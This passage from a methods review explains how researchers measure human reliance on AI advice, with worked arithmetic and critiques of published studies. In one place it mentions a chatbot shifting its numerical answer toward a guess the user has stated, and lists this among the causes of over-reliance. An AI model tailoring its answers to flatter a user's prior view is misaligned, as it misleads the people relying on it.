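and estimates *w* from all the answers together. In the simplest version, the researcher multiplies each gap by the movement towards the advice, adds up the products, and divides by the sum of the squared gaps. Suppose a person answers three questions on which the gaps are 2, 20 and 60. Where the gap is 2 they move 8 away from the advice, and on the others they move 6 and 18 towards it. The separate weights are −4, 0.3 and 0.3, which average −1.13, or 0.2 after clipping. The regression gives (−16 + 120 + 1,080) ÷ (4 + 400 + 3,600) = 0.30. A question with a gap of zero adds nothing to either sum, so the researcher doesn't need a special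 rule for it.

The full version is a mixed-effects regression, which estimates an overall weight and lets it differ between people and questions. Researchers can then test whether the weight changes with expertise or with the source of the advice. Rebholz reanalysed the experiment with national security professionals this way and again found that the professionals gave advice less weight and that only the lay participants gave more weight to the algorithm. Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024) also replicated the preference for algorithmic advice, so clipping doesn't seem to have created it.

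A regression squares the gap between the advice and the initial estimate, so a question with a gap of 60 counts 900 times as much as one with a gap of 2. The result therefore depends on which gaps the experiment contains, because people don't give near and distant advice the same weight. Schultze and colleagues found that people are much more likely to keep their estimate when the advice is close to it. A single overall *w* also still doesn't show whether people averaged their estimate with the advice or chose one of the two.

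If researchers randomly vary the advice, regression can recover an average weight without a first estimate. For example, if people who see a number 20 units higher give answers that are 6 units higher on average, the average weight is 6 ÷ 20 = 0.3. Researchers can therefore use the measure in concurrent designs, but they can't calculate a weight for each person.

None of these methods measures a change in certainty. Soll, Palley and Rader (2022), in *The Bad Thing About Good Advice*, argue that research on single best guesses has given a narrow picture of what it means to heed advice. They propose measuring how advice changes the probabilities a person assigns to all the possible answers, which covers both the best guess and the confidence in it. This requires participants to give much more than one number per question.

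Language models raise a more basic difficulty, because a reply may contain no single value to put into the formula. The formula works without change when a chatbot replies with one number, but not when it gives a range, two methods and a warning. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that the output of language models can be partly correct or subjective.

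### The weight that minimises error

Halfway is the right standard for two equally good people with unrelated errors. AI systems are often much better or worse than the person they advise, and they may make similar mistakes. Call the spread of the person's errors σₚ, the spread of the AI's errors σₐ, and the correlation between the errors ρ. Assume that neither tends to be too high or too low. If the person gives the advice the weight *w*, the final error is *w* times the AI's error plus (1 − *w*) times the person's own. The square of its spread is

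- *w*²σₐ² + (1 − *w*)²σₚ² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)ρσₐσₚ

To find the smallest value, set the derivative with respect to *w* to zero and solve:

- best weight = (σₚ² − ρσₐσₚ) ÷ (σₚ² + σₐ² − 2ρσₐσₚ)

Suppose the person's errors have a standard deviation of 20 and the AI's have one of 10. If the errors are independent, the best weight on the AI's estimate is 400 ÷ 500 = 0.8. If they correlate at 0.5, the best weight is (400 − 100) ÷ (500 − 200) = 1.0, so the person should copy the AI. The person's own estimate still contains information, but it tends to be wrong in the same direction as the AI's, so mixing it in no longer reduces the expected error.

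The table shows the spread of the final errors for several pairs and weights. Lower is better.

| Person's spread, AI's spread, correlation | Weight 0 | Weight 0.3 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.8 | Weight 1 | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 0 | 20.0 | 15.2 | 14.1 | 16.5 | 20.0 | 0.5 |
| 20, 10, 0 | 20.0 | 14.3 | 11.2 | 8.9 | 10.0 | 0.8 |
| 20, 10, 0.5 | 20.0 | 15.7 | 13.2 | 10.6 | 10.0 | 1.0 |
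| 10, 20, 0 | 10.0 | 9.2 | 11.2 | 16.1 | 20.0 | 0.2 |

Whether a given weight counts as over-reliance depends on the pair. A weight of 0.8 is exactly right for one of these pairs, but for the pair with the weaker AI it leads to much larger errors than ignoring the advice would. A weight of 0.3, which is typical of people advised by other people, is too high for the pair with the weaker AI and too low for the rest. It still brings about four-fifths of the possible improvement when the adviser is as good as the person, but only about half when the AI is better and its errors are independent of the person's. So discounting advice by the usual amount probably loses more of the possible improvement as advisers get better.

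If errors are independent, copying the more accurate source beats averaging only when the other source's spread is more than about 1.7 times as large (the square root of 3). In the table's pair with spreads of 20 and 10, the ratio is 2, so copying the AI gives a spread of 10.0, against 11.2 for averaging. Copying only helps a person who knows which source is better, because copying the wrong one gives a spread of 20.

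The best weight can exceed 1. If the person's errors have a spread of 20, the AI's have a spread of 10, and the correlation between them is 0.8, the best weight is 240 ÷ 180 = 1.33. When both tend to miss in the same direction and the person misses by more, the truth probably lies beyond the AI's estimate. The best weight can also exceed 1 when a chatbot adapts its answer to the user, a tendency that Ibrahim and colleagues list among the causes of over-reliance. Suppose the user mentions their guess of 100, and a model that would have answered 160 replies 130 instead. If 0.8 was the right weight for the unadapted answer, the best final estimate is 148, which is a weight of 48 ÷ 30 = 1.6 on the number the user sees. A user who copies 130 scores 1 on the usual measure but has moved too little. If weights above 1 are clipped to 1, a user who answers 148 gets the same score.

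Researchers can estimate the spreads and the correlation only if they know the correct answers to many questions, and participants usually don't know either quantity. If an experiment uses one photograph and the advice is wrong by one pound, a weight near 1 looks ideal in hindsight, but participants could not have known how accurate the advice was. It seems fairer to judge them against the weight their information justified, as Logg and colleagues did when they told participants how many people's estimates the advice was based on.

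Even a correct average weight can come from poor judgement if the AI's accuracy varies. Suppose the person's errors have a standard deviation of 20, while the AI's have a standard deviation of 5 on half of the questions and 40 on the other half, all independent. The best weights on the AI's advice are 0.94 for the questions it handles well and 0.20 for the others, which average 0.57. Someone who can tell the two kinds of question apart and uses these weights has a root-mean-square error of about 13. Someone who gives all advice a weight of 0.57 has an error of about 18, only slightly better than the 20 they would have working alone.

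## Following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice

Somebody can give advice the right average weight, or switch at the right average rate, and still follow it on the wrong questions. To catch this, researchers split the cases by whether the advice was correct. The simplest way to do so gives two rates:

- over-reliance rate = final answers that match incorrect advice ÷ all cases with incorrect advice
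- under-reliance rate = final answers that differ from correct advice ÷ all cases with correct advice

In the 100-case example, the AI is wrong in 20 cases and Ruth ends up with its answer in 16 of them, so her over-reliance rate is 80%. The AI is right in the other 80 cases and she ends up with a different answer in 5, so her under-reliance rate is about 6%. Judging by these figures, Ruth accepts almost any advice.

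But in 10 of those 16 cases, Ruth had given the wrong answer before she saw the advice, so the advice misled her in only 6. Even a perfect judge of the advice would have an over-reliance rate of 50% here, because advice that matches a wrong answer gives no reason to doubt it. Somebody who never looks at the advice would also have a rate of 50%.

If people never abandon an answer that the AI has confirmed, the over-reliance rate is *k* + (1 − *k*) × *g*. Here *k* is the share of wrong-advice cases in which the person had already made the same mistake, and *g* is how often they give up a right answer for wrong advice. For Ruth this is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. If a course teaches people the task but nothing about AI, and *k* falls from 0.7 to 0.3 while *g* stays at 0.3, their over-reliance rate falls from 79% to 51%, although they are as easy to mislead as before.

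The simple rates have the advantage that researchers can calculate them without a first answer. Raees and Papangelis counted 13 studies that used an over-reliance measure but only 8 that used an under-reliance measure. Reporting over-reliance alone is risky because people can lower it just by rejecting more advice, whether correct or incorrect.

### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

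Schemmer and colleagues removed the overlap by counting only cases where the person and the AI started out on different sides:

- relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where the person switches from a wrong answer to the AI's right one ÷ cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right
- relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the person keeps a right answer against wrong advice ÷ cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong

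Ruth was initially wrong and the AI right in 20 cases. She switched to the AI's answer in 15 of them, so her RAIR is 75%. She was initially right and the AI wrong in 10 cases, and she kept her answer in 4 of them, so her RSR is 40%. Some studies also report accuracy on disagreement cases, the share of these cases in which the final answer is right. For Ruth this is (15 + 4) ÷ 30, or 63%.

| Person | Over-reliance rate | Under-reliance rate | RAIR | RSR | Accuracy on disagreement cases |
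|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores all advice | 50% | 25% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Tom | 50% | 14% | 45% | 100% | 63% |
| Ruth | 80% | 6% | 75% | 40% | 63% |
| Perfect judge of the advice | 50% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Accepts all advice | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 67% |

Ruth and Tom have the same accuracy on disagreement cases, 63%, but differ in RAIR and RSR. Accuracy on these cases is an average of RAIR and RSR, weighted by the number of cases of each kind. Here the AI is right in 20 of the 30 disagreements, so RAIR counts twice as much as RSR. With 15 cases of each kind, Ruth would score 57.5% and Tom 72.5%. Their 63% is also below the 67% that a person would get by accepting all advice without any judgement.

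RAIR and RSR can also show whether the person and the AI do better together than either does alone, which is called complementary performance. Schemmer and colleagues say that people rely appropriately, in the strict sense, only if they reach it, and they give a condition for this:

- RSR × (cases where only the person is right) > (1 − RAIR) × (cases where only the AI is right)

The left side is what the person adds to the AI's score, and the right side is what the person loses by rejecting correct advice. Ruth adds 4 points and loses 5, so she finishes one point below the AI.

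This condition only compares the pair with the AI. For the pair to also beat the person's own first answers, RAIR × (cases where only the AI is right) must exceed (1 − RSR) × (cases where only the person is right). Ruth meets this second condition by 15 to 6. It matters when the person is better than the AI. Suppose only the person is right in 20 cases and only the AI in 10, with an RSR of 80% and a RAIR of 20%. The person meets the published condition by 16 to 8, but loses 4 right answers and gains only 2, so they would have done better alone.

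### Eight combinations and three sets of labels

The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Raees and Papangelis found three ways of labelling them. The older, traditional view leaves out the first answer. Ten of the studies used the appropriateness view of Schemmer and colleagues, and two used the dominance view of Cabitza and colleagues (2023), which is based on whether the technology's influence on the person did good or harm.

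| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Ruth's cases | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Over-reliance | No label | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Appropriate reliance | No label | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
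| Wrong | Right | Right | 15 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 6 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 4 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Under-reliance | No label | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | 60 | Appropriate reliance | No label | Beneficial reliance |

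Ruth over-relies in 16 cases under the traditional view and in 6 under the appropriateness view. Under the dominance view, every switch to the AI's answer is over-reliance, including the 15 that corrected a mistake, so she over-relies in 21 cases. Papers that use different views can therefore report very different amounts of over-reliance for the same behaviour.

The labels also differ for cases where the person and the AI are both wrong and the person then finds the right answer. On a yes/no question this looks like luck, but with more options a person might notice a flaw in the AI's argument and work out the correct answer. Schemmer and colleagues treat this as collaboration and leave it out of their measure. An AI whose mistakes helped people in this way would not raise either RAIR or RSR by doing so.

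Researchers who take the dominance view also calculate different numbers. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, set out its two odds ratios. With *N* as the total number of cases, they are:

- automation bias = [right answers given up for wrong advice ÷ (*N* − that number)] × [(*N* − right answers kept against wrong advice) ÷ right answers kept against wrong advice]
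- detrimental algorithmic aversion = [wrong answers kept against right advice ÷ (*N* − that number)] × [(*N* − wrong answers given up for right advice) ÷ wrong answers given up for right advice]

For Ruth, automation bias is (6 ÷ 94) × (96 ÷ 4) = 1.53, and detrimental algorithmic aversion is (5 ÷ 95) × (85 ÷ 15) = 0.30. Automation bias above 1 is meant to indicate that the AI's influence is harmful, while detrimental algorithmic aversion below 1 is meant to indicate that it is helpful, so the AI's influence on Ruth is classified as both harmful and helpful.

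These ratios add little to RAIR and RSR. When disagreements are a small share of cases, automation bias is close to (1 − RSR) ÷ RSR, which is 1.5 for Ruth, and aversion is close to (1 − RAIR) ÷ RAIR, which is 0.33. Someone who blindly follows the AI in 60% of disagreements would also have an automation bias above 1 and an aversion below 1, because those values only mean that a person switches to the AI's answer in more than half of the relevant cases.

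Casolin and colleagues used these frameworks in an experiment with 274 people to compare styles of explanation. Some participants saw which features of the input had most influenced the AI's advice, some saw similar examples, and some saw both. None of these explanations improved any form of reliance compared with advice alone. Explanations that contained examples seemed to make the AI easier to understand, but people who saw them also relied more on wrong advice.

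### Discrimination and the readiness to switch

Neither RAIR nor RSR alone shows whether a person can tell correct advice from incorrect advice. On yes/no questions, a person who switches to the AI's answer in a random share *p* of disagreements will have a RAIR of about *p* and an RSR of about 1 − *p*, so the two add up to about 1. Random switching can therefore produce a RAIR of 80% or an RSR of 80%, but is unlikely to produce both.

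A better sign of judgement is RAIR + RSR − 1. On yes/no questions, this equals the share of right advice a person switches to minus the share of wrong advice they switch to. The difference is 15 percentage points for Ruth (75% − 60%) and 45 points for Tom. Signal detection theory, a statistical framework for separating the ability to tell two things apart from the readiness to say yes, offers more refined versions of this difference.

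In the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, participants who saw only the AI's verdict had a RAIR of 29.6% and an RSR of 71.9%. They switched to the AI's answer in 29.6% of the cases where it was right and they were wrong, and in 28.1% of the cases where it was wrong and they were right, a difference of only 1.5 points. They mostly stuck to their own answers, which produces a high RSR whether or not a person can judge the advice. The high RSR therefore doesn't establish that people could recognise wrong advice, which is how the researchers interpreted it.

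Participants who also saw the highlighted words had a RAIR of 38.9% and an RSR of 69.5%. The rise in RAIR was borderline significant (*p* = 0.05), and the fall in RSR was not significant (*p* = 0.54). Schemmer and colleagues concluded that the highlights didn't simply make people follow more advice, since that would have lowered RSR significantly.

That inference is weaker than it sounds, because a change that is not significant may still be real. The relevant comparison is the gap, which rose from 1.5 to 8.3 points, an increase of 6.8. Each of the four percentages has a standard error of about 3 points, so if their errors were independent, the increase would have a standard error of about 6 points and could easily be chance. The true uncertainty may be smaller, because people who follow more advice overall tend to have a higher RAIR and a lower RSR, and those differences partly cancel in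 the sum. Calculating the gap for each participant and comparing the groups would settle whether it grew.

Accuracy fell from 55.5% to 53.9% in the group shown only the verdict and rose from 53.9% to 56.3% in the group also shown highlights. The difference between these changes was significant (*p* = 0.02), but part of it comes from the highlights group starting lower, and the final accuracies did not differ significantly. The researchers concluded that neither group reached complementary performance. The verdict-only group was more accurate than the program, which was right on half of the chosen reviews, but less accurate than in its own first answers. This is why the published condition must compare final answers with people's first answers as well as with the program's.

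Calling reliance appropriate whenever RAIR and RSR are both above 50% would mostly favor people whose readiness to switch is near the middle. Anybody who passes must have a positive gap, but it can be tiny. Someone with 51% on both would pass with a gap of 2 points, while Tom, with a gap of 45 points, would fail because his RAIR is 45%.

A large gap doesn't prove that people can spot the AI's mistakes, either. In the earlier example, the AI's errors are random, and the person keeps their own answers on easy cases, where they are right 90% of the time, and takes the AI's answers on hard ones, where they are right only 50% of the time. Their RAIR is 83% and their RSR is 64%, which gives a gap of 48 points. That gap comes entirely from knowing when their own answers are unreliable, a skill that training people to find flaws in the AI's output would not improve.

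### Advice from a language model

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, used a similar pair of measures to test ways of presenting a chatbot's advice. They gave 400 people two difficult five-option logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Participants answered alone, read advice generated with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers deliberately made about half of the advice wrong.

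One group saw the plain advice and another saw it with a reminder to verify it. A third group saw highlights on words with high model uncertainty, and a fourth saw reasoning that pointed to an answer without stating it.

| Advice on the logic questions | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% | 10 points |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 56% | 27 points |
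| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 14 points |
| Reasoning without the answer | 58% | 63% | 21 points |

Highlighting uncertain words led people to reject more wrong advice but also to follow less right advice, so the gap between the rates at which they followed right and wrong advice hardly changed. Only the reminder led people both to follow more right advice and to reject more wrong advice. Bo and colleagues divide each group's rate of following right advice by its rate of following wrong advice. The reminder raised this ratio from 1.17 to 1.62 (*p* = 0.04).

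That result is fairly weak evidence for reminders. The researchers made 36 comparisons with plain advice across this task and another, so about two would be significant at the 5% level by chance alone. Eight were, so some of the effects are probably real, but the reminder's effect on the ratio did not recur in the other task.

The ratio can also be misleadingly high for people who hardly use advice. Someone who follows 10% of right advice and 2% of wrong advice has a gap of only 8 points and misses most of the AI's help, but their ratio is 5, compared with 1.25 for Ruth. Tom never follows wrong advice, so calculating his ratio would require dividing by zero.

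Bo and colleagues also define RSR differently from Schemmer and colleagues. When the person and the AI give different wrong answers, Bo and colleagues count a switch to the AI's answer as over-reliance. They argue that switching gains the person nothing, and that people learn more by working on the problem themselves. Suppose a person keeps 12 of 20 right answers against wrong advice, and does not switch to the AI's answer in 4 of 20 cases where both are wrong. Their RSR is 60% by the original definition and 40% by this one. The wider definition has the advantage that 1 − RSR is exactly the rate of following wrong advice, so the gap has the same meaning on questions with several options.

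The other task was to estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. The researchers had to decide how far an estimate must move towards the advice to count as following it, and they tried three cut-offs. In the group with plain advice:

| Counts as following if the weight of advice is above | Followed better advice | Rejected worse advice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 91% | 15% | 6 points |
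| 0.5 | 80% | 39% | 19 points |
| 0.99 | 47% | 68% | 15 points |

The same answers look like severe over-reliance at the lowest cut-off and like caution at the highest. A study can get nearly any over-reliance rate depending on which single cut-off it uses, so it should at least report rates at several, as Bo and colleagues did.

Another problem with sorting estimates into followed and rejected is that advice can help even when it is less accurate than the person's own guess. Suppose a jar holds 400 chickpeas, the person guesses 350 and the AI estimates 480. The AI's estimate is further off, but moving halfway to it gives 415, which is closer than the person would get by either copying the advice or ignoring it.

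Advice in the form of a short list causes similar problems. Suppose a person first answers that a patient has influenza, a program then says "influenza or dengue", and the truth is dengue. The advice seems correct because the list contains the truth, but it also seems to agree with the person because it contains their answer. Neither RAIR nor RSR would include the case, even though the person needed to change their answer. Researchers would also need to account for the length of the list, because a longer list is more likely to contain the truth but helps less.

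### Rare answers

Pooling all cases can also mislead when one answer is much rarer than the other. Suppose a radiologist and a program read 1,000 scans, 10 of which show a tumour.

| Who is right at first | Scans with a tumour | Healthy scans |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 6 | 860 |
| Only the radiologist | 1 | 80 |
| Only the program | 2 | 40 |
| Neither | 1 | 10 |

Whenever she and the program disagree, the radiologist decides that the scan is healthy. She accepts the program's advice on 40 of the 42 scans where only it was right, a RAIR of 95%, and keeps her own answer on 80 of the 81 where only she was right, an RSR of 99%. Her errors fall from 53 to 14. But she finds 6 of the 10 tumours, compared with 7 before she saw the advice, because she gives up the one tumour that only she had seen. She also rejects the program's correct warnings about two tumours she had missed.

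Her RAIR and RSR are both 100% on healthy scans and both 0% on scans with tumours. Reporting the two groups separately makes the problem obvious, though the tumour figures are based on only three scans.

In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 people to decide from a list of symptoms whether invented patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Each participant judged 60 cases with each of two programs. One program had learned from equal numbers of cases of each disease, while about 90% of the other's training cases were dengue, so it diagnosed dengue too often. The researchers selected 30 right and 30 wrong diagnoses from each program, so that both were equally accurate in the experiment.

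With the balanced program, participants had an average RAIR of 55% and an RSR of 58%. With the program that favoured dengue, RSR rose to 75% but RAIR fell to 12%. Von Felten and colleagues suggest that people noticed the bias and stopped relying on the program even when it was right.

Another possible explanation is that participants had read in the instructions that the programs were for use in Europe, where dengue was "very rare", with only six locally acquired cases reported. Participants who believed this had good reason to doubt a diagnosis of dengue. But dengue was far more common in the selected cases than that description implied, so reasonable doubt was scored as under-reliance. Participants still chose dengue more often after seeing this program's advice, so they did not dismiss it entirely.

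The researchers also called participants "collaborative" if their RAIR and RSR were both above 33%, which they treated as chance because there were three diseases. Twenty of the 46 qualified with the balanced program and none with the other one. But 33% is the chance score for somebody who picks a final answer at random from the three diseases. Somebody who tosses a coin to choose between their own answer and the AI's scores about 50% on both measures and also counts as collaborative, as does anyone who blindly follows between 33% and 67% of the advice.

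### Too few cases per person

Dropping the cases where the person and the AI agree leaves little data on each participant. In the hotel-review experiment, participants working alone were right about 55% of the time, so with 8 right and 8 wrong AI verdicts, a typical participant had about 4 cases for each measure. With 4 cases, RAIR can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and its standard error is about 23 points for somebody whose true switching rate is 30%. That is precise enough to compare groups of 100 people, but not to judge whether a particular person relies well.

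RAIR is undefined (0 ÷ 0) for participants who get every correct-advice case right on their own, because they have no wrong answers for the AI to correct. A participant who is right 90% of the time has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of getting all 8 of these cases right. Excluding participants with no RAIR removes mainly the most skilled ones.

Pooling everyone's cases avoids this, but gives more weight to people who make more mistakes. If one person switches in their only relevant case and another in 5 of 20, their average RAIR is 62.5%, while the pooled figure is 6 ÷ 21, or 29%. Researchers need to state which they report. Bo and colleagues pooled across participants, while von Felten and colleagues calculated scores for each person.

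Experiments that use a realistic share of wrong advice need far more cases. If a program is right 86% of the time, people are right 55% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, only about 8 cases in 100 will have both wrong advice and a right first answer. Each person would have to review about 130 cases to get ten of these. Researchers usually reduce the number of reviews by picking extra cases with wrong advice, but people who notice this may become more suspicious.

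### Scores that mix both kinds of case

Many researchers still rely on overall accuracy, which can rise even when people get no better at telling good advice from bad. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge whether the prices of 16 used cars were reasonable, with advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The design was concurrent, meaning that participants saw the advice alongside the task, so they gave no answers before seeing it. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right on 75% of them, and scored participants against the judgement of three car experts.

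Some participants saw only the overall verdict. Others also saw explanations, two separate verdicts (one based on the photographs and one on the technical details), or both. The researchers defined appropriate reliance as a correct final decision. The rate ranged from 61.8% in the group that saw only the overall verdict to 66.9% in the group that saw all the information.

Explanations raised the score by about 3 points, which was significant in the one-sided test the researchers had planned (*p* = 0.025). But they did so mainly by making people follow more advice:

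| Mishra and colleagues | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 40.0% | 37.7% |

The effect of explanations on how often participants followed advice did not differ detectably between correct and incorrect advice. This is not strong evidence that the effect was the same for both, since only a quarter of the decisions involved incorrect advice. Without participants' answers from before they saw the advice, we cannot tell how often those who followed incorrect advice would have made the same error on their own.

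The advice was right three times as often as it was wrong, so following more of it raised accuracy. Explanations added 0.75 × 4.7 points and subtracted 0.25 × 2.3, a net gain of about 3 points. Participants would have scored 75% by accepting all the advice, better than any of the four groups did. When participants rejected the advice, they were more than twice as likely to turn a right answer into a wrong one as the reverse.

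Showing the separate verdicts had a similar effect. People followed the overall advice more often when the verdicts agreed, although the researchers had made sure it was equally accurate when the verdicts disagreed. Across all the cars, people followed correct advice 4.9 points more often and rejected incorrect advice 6.1 points less often, which raised their score by about 2 points. If they had responded the same way to a program that was right only half the time, the display would have lowered their score by 0.6 points.

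## Comparing people with an ideal user of the same advice

Suppose a doctor works with a program that is right 95% of the time. Alone she is right 70% of the time, and she can't tell which of the program's answers, or which of her own, are likely to be wrong. Her best strategy is to accept every recommendation, but it gets the worst possible scores if a researcher judges her by outcome. Each time she accepts wrong advice, which happens in 5% of her cases, the researcher counts it as over-reliance, so her over-reliance rate is 100% and her RSR is 0%.

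Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) describes the usual standard for appropriate reliance as outcome-graded, because it depends on whether the advice turned out to be correct. Fok and Weld prefer a strategy-graded standard, under which people rely appropriately if they accept advice when they should expect the AI to do better than they would, and reject it otherwise.

### Judging the choice or the outcome

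The argument against scoring by outcome has four premises:

1. People decide whether to follow advice before they know if it is correct.
2. A fair standard for a decision uses only what the person could have known when making it.
3. If two cases look identical to the person and come with the same advice, a fair standard therefore gives both decisions the same verdict.
4. Scoring by outcome gives them opposite verdicts whenever the advice turns out right in one case and wrong in the other.

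Scoring by outcome is an unfair way to judge the decision to follow advice. Fok and Weld illustrate this with two loan applications that are identical on paper. The AI predicts that neither borrower will default, and then one of them does. Scoring by outcome counts accepting the advice as appropriate for one application and inappropriate for the other, though nobody could have told them apart.

Premise 2 leaves the most room for disagreement, because it is often unclear what a person could have known. If the doctor knows only the program's track record, she should always follow it. If she also knows that it is less accurate on blurred scans, she should check those herself, much as Fok and Weld's experienced photographers override a camera's automatic exposure in snow. If she knows that it almost never raises a false alarm, she can accept its alarms and spend her time on the scans it labels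 healthy. The more she knows, the more of the program's errors she could have caught. If she could recognise every error, the two standards would agree.

Raees and Papangelis, by contrast, say that users who accept everything from a highly accurate system are merely complying with it, so their reliance is not appropriate even if they perform well. This disagreement is partly about words, because the doctor has made a sensible choice but lacks the ability to tell good advice from bad, and "appropriate reliance" could refer to either.

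Scores based on outcomes are still useful, because they show where harm occurs. If the program's 5% of errors fall mostly on patients with darker skin, a hospital needs to know, and judging whether each doctor made a reasonable bet will not reveal it. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), non-experts did an art task and professionals did a dermatology task, and some of the AI advice in each was misleading. On the misleading trials, average performance was 0.34 in art and 0.44 in dermatology, against a baseline of 0.51 for both. Those losses are real even if no one was at fault. The outcome standard also remains in use. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest defining over-reliance on a language model as relying on it and not achieving the desired outcome.

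Fok and Weld also object that people can score well on outcome-graded reliance and still make poor decisions. They imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who classify images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Both can verify its answers perfectly, so they accept the right ones and solve the rest themselves. Avery is right 80% of the time alone and finishes at 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%, while Blake, who is right 50% of the time alone, finishes at 55%. Both have near-perfect reliance scores. This seems less damaging than the loan example, because nobody should expect a measure of reliance to capture how good people are at the task.

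### Signal detection

In the art task, people whose performance suffered less from misleading advice tended to be less accurate on the 19 trials with correct advice (a correlation of −0.61). Some may have withstood bad advice simply by following less advice of any kind, which is another problem that outcome scores don't solve. On average, participants followed correct advice in 31% of the relevant cases and incorrect advice in 33%.

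Signal detection theory separates the two possibilities. Green and Swets (1966) described it for people trying to detect a faint signal in noise, and *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses it to model people who work with automated warnings. Langer and colleagues (2024) proposed applying it to the detection of AI errors, and Berger and colleagues applied that proposal to cases where the person and the AI disagree.

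The theory assumes that each piece of advice strikes the person as more or less convincing. Correct advice is more convincing on average, but the two kinds overlap, and the person switches whenever the advice passes some cut-off. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the average for correct advice and the average for incorrect advice, in standard deviations. Bias, written *c*, is the position of the cut-off relative to the point halfway between those averages. A negative *c* means that the person follows advice readily, and a positive *c* means that they are reluctant. The formulas are:

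- *d′* = z(share of correct advice followed) − z(share of incorrect advice followed)
- *c* = −½ × [z(share of correct advice followed) + z(share of incorrect advice followed)]

Here z turns a share into a position on a bell curve. For example, 75% of a bell curve lies below the point 0.67 standard deviations above its mean, so z(0.75) = 0.67.

In the 100-case example, Ruth's follow rates of 75% for correct advice and 60% for incorrect advice give a sensitivity of 0.67 − 0.25 = 0.42 and a bias of −½ × (0.67 + 0.25) = −0.46. She leans towards following advice and only weakly distinguishes correct from incorrect advice. Shown one correct and one incorrect piece of advice, a person with this sensitivity would pick the correct one about 62% of the time.

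The table shows what would happen if Ruth kept her sensitivity but moved her cut-off.

| Ruth's cut-off | Bias *c* | Follows correct advice | Follows incorrect advice | Gap | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant | +0.63 | 34% | 20% | 14 points | 74.7% |
| Neutral | 0 | 58% | 42% | 17 points | 77.5% |
| Actual | −0.46 | 75% | 60% | 15 points | 79.0% |
| Best for accuracy | −1.65 | 97% | 92% | 4 points | 80.1% |

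With the best cut-off she would follow almost everything, because the AI is right in two-thirds of the disagreements and she can barely tell when. The gap between her follow rates for correct and incorrect advice would shrink from 15 points to 4, although she would be no worse at judging advice. So the gap is a poor way to compare people who differ a lot in their willingness to follow, and sensitivity is better if the bell-curve assumption holds. Researchers can't test that assumption with one pair of follow rates and would need more data, such as confidence ratings.

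Sensitivity is also unstable with few cases. Tom never followed incorrect advice, and z(0) is minus infinity, so his sensitivity is infinite. A common fix adds half a case to each count of followed advice and one case to each total, which gives Tom a sensitivity of about 1.6. If he had followed incorrect advice once, it would be about 1.0.

Across the 10 datasets of Berger and colleagues, people followed opposing advice 34% of the time when it was correct and 20% of the time when it was incorrect. These pooled rates give a sensitivity of 0.43 and a bias of +0.63, so the typical participant discriminated about as well as Ruth but leaned the opposite way, toward rejecting advice. What people should change depends on the task. On the fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%, and Berger and colleagues conclude that taking more advice would have helped a lot.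 On the book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. People's bias there was already close to neutral, and only a large gain in discrimination would have helped much.

Berger and colleagues also compared giving people advice with a procedure that shows the advice to nobody. One person and the AI answer independently, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen either answer breaks the tie. This procedure did better than giving people advice in all 10 datasets, by 4.5 percentage points overall. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of disagreements where it was right and 53% where it was wrong, which gives a sensitivity of 0.48 and a bias of −0.31 by the same formulas. People who never saw the advice therefore separated the AI's right answers from its wrong ones about as well as people who were weighing it. By this arithmetic, most of the improvement came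 from siding with the AI more often, and accepting all the advice would have done about as well as the procedure on average.

In four of the datasets, different people worked with and without advice, so Berger and colleagues estimated the follow rates by comparing the two groups on each case. They set the follow rate to zero when everyone in the unaided group already agreed with the AI, although there was no disagreement to resolve. This probably understates how often people follow advice, especially correct advice, because unanimous agreement is more common when the AI is right.

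Signal detection can also describe the task itself, in which case the same symbols have different meanings. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. A "hit" was spotting a theme that was there, so a lower *c* meant more readiness to say "present", whether or not the AI had said so. Some participants had no help, some explored the evidence with a tool that made no recommendation, and the others received recommendations from a simulated AI that was 70% accurate. The recommendations lowered *c* by 0.19 to 0.34, but sensitivity and accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

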